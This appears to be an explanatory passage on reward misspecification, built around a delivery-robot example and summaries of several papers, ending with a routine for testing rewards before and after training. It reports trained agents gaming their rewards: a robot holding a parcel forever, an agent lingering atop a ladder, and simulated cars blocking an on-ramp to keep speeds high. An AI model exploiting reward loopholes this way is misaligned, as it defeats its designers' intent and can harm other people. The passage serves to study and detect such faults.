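The circling car earns points for driving north, which people want only as a means of arriving. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small mistake of this kind can ruin the result. Its example has three abstract states, which could describe a delivery robot.

| Situation | True reward per step | Faulty reward per step |
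|---|---|---|
| Waiting for an order | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying the parcel | −1 | +1 |
| Delivering it | +20 | +20 |

Suppose a waiting robot has a 1% chance of getting an order at each step. It then needs one step to carry the parcel and one to deliver it, so a full cycle takes 102 steps on average. A robot that always delivers averages about 0.19 true reward per step (19/102) and about 0.21 faulty reward per step (21/102).

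A robot that picks up one parcel and holds it forever gets 1 per step from the faulty reward, nearly five times as much. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. The best policy under the faulty reward is therefore the worst under the true reward. Even a reward of 0.2 for carrying, a hundredth of the reward for delivering, would make holding the parcel the best policy.

Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, in this three-state example, if the reward for each state includes any fixed share of the state's long-term value, training to the optimum gives the worst possible result once the final reward is large enough and new orders are rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the system can't reach the goal often but can easily linger at an unrewarding stage on the way. In their example, an agent trained with a learned reward to play the game Montezuma's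 Revenge climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

Whether the fault matters depends on how often orders arrive. With the +1 for carrying, delivering is the better policy only when the chance of an order is above 1 in 19 per step. A designer who tested the robot in a busy simulated warehouse would see it deliver every parcel, but the same reward would fail in a quiet one.

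A test set of prompt deliveries and idle robots wouldn't reveal the fault either, because a delivery returns 21 and waiting returns 0. These rankings would:

| People prefer | To | Faulty returns |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering at once, then waiting ten steps | Holding the parcel for ten extra steps, then delivering | 21 against 31 |
| Waiting ten steps without a parcel | Holding a parcel for ten steps | 0 against 10 |

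The waiting pair is decisive in this example. If holding a parcel had a lower return than waiting, holding it forever couldn't be the best policy.

Before training, a tester can make pairs like these by taking a good demonstration and adding a delay or repetition wherever the reward gives points along the way. For the car, one extra lap of the block raises the return from 1,000 to 1,100, which exposes the loophole.

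People judging the robot's behavior should see complete runs. Marklund and colleagues point out that people choose between short clips partly by what they expect to happen next, so a clip that ends with the robot holding a parcel looks promising. A reward learned from such choices can give credit for holding the parcel in itself, and that reward would probably pass a check against more short clips.

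### Retesting after each change

The same error in a reward can harm one system but not another. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed this for a common way of training language models, which makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. They found that a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never gives has little effect. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help, because the model might otherwise settle on it and take a long time to find a better one. For the same reason, partial credit can slow learning if the model is initially much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

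An error in the reward that didn't matter before can affect training when the starting model or learning algorithm changes. Shang and colleagues adjusted the usual accuracy measure to weight each error by how harmful it was expected to be for a given model. The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes still predicted them poorly.

Learned rewards have a related problem. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a learned reward can fail to train a new policy from scratch, and that checking only the policy trained alongside the reward may not reveal this. The paper recommends training a new policy as part of the evaluation.

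*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method that retests a reward automatically in a loop. In one of its four tasks, self-driving cars merge onto a highway and the reward is the average speed of all vehicles. The trained cars blocked the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic fast by preventing other cars from merging. The method compares runs like these with runs from a reference policy, which in this task copied a few demonstrations of human-like driving. It then learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward for the behavior in the rejected runs, retrains and compares again.

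The final policies outperformed the reference policy on all four tasks. The preferences came from a known true reward with some random error, so the experiments don't show how well the loop works with real judges. In a task about giving insulin to diabetes patients, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the results worse. A repaired reward therefore needs another check if training is extended.

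Comparing the trained system's behaviour with a reference is efficient because it directly tests the behaviour the reward currently favours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a case in which one such comparison is enough to find the fault. With 100 possible actions, random comparisons would need 50 on average.

They also prove that once retraining stops changing the policy, the policy is at least as good as the reference. The proof assumes error-free judgements and a comparison of every possible pair of runs. Even then, the loop can stop at a policy that is better than the reference but far from the best, because every new comparison agrees with the reward.

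For a reward that people check by hand, the routine could go like this:

1. Record the trained system from the same starting situations as the human demonstrations, with the controller and time limit it will have in use. Include its highest-return runs, because loopholes are most likely to show up there.
2. Ask people to rank each run against the matching demonstration, without telling them which is which or what either one scored.
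3. Compute both returns and compare them with the ranking, as in the table below.
4. Repair the reward or the training, retrain, and record new runs.

| People prefer | Higher return | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Trained system | The reward has a loophole or lacks a measurement; edit out the bad part to find it |
| Demonstration | Demonstration | The reward is right about this pair, and the system hasn't learned the task well enough |
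| Trained system | Trained system | The system has improved on the demonstration |
| Trained system | Demonstration | The reward undervalues something the system does well |

If the reward changes, the old rankings are still valid, so a tester can recompute the returns for every old pair before asking anyone to judge new runs. If the learning algorithm, the starting policy or the length of training changes instead, this check gives the same results as before, so the tester needs new runs to find any new fault.
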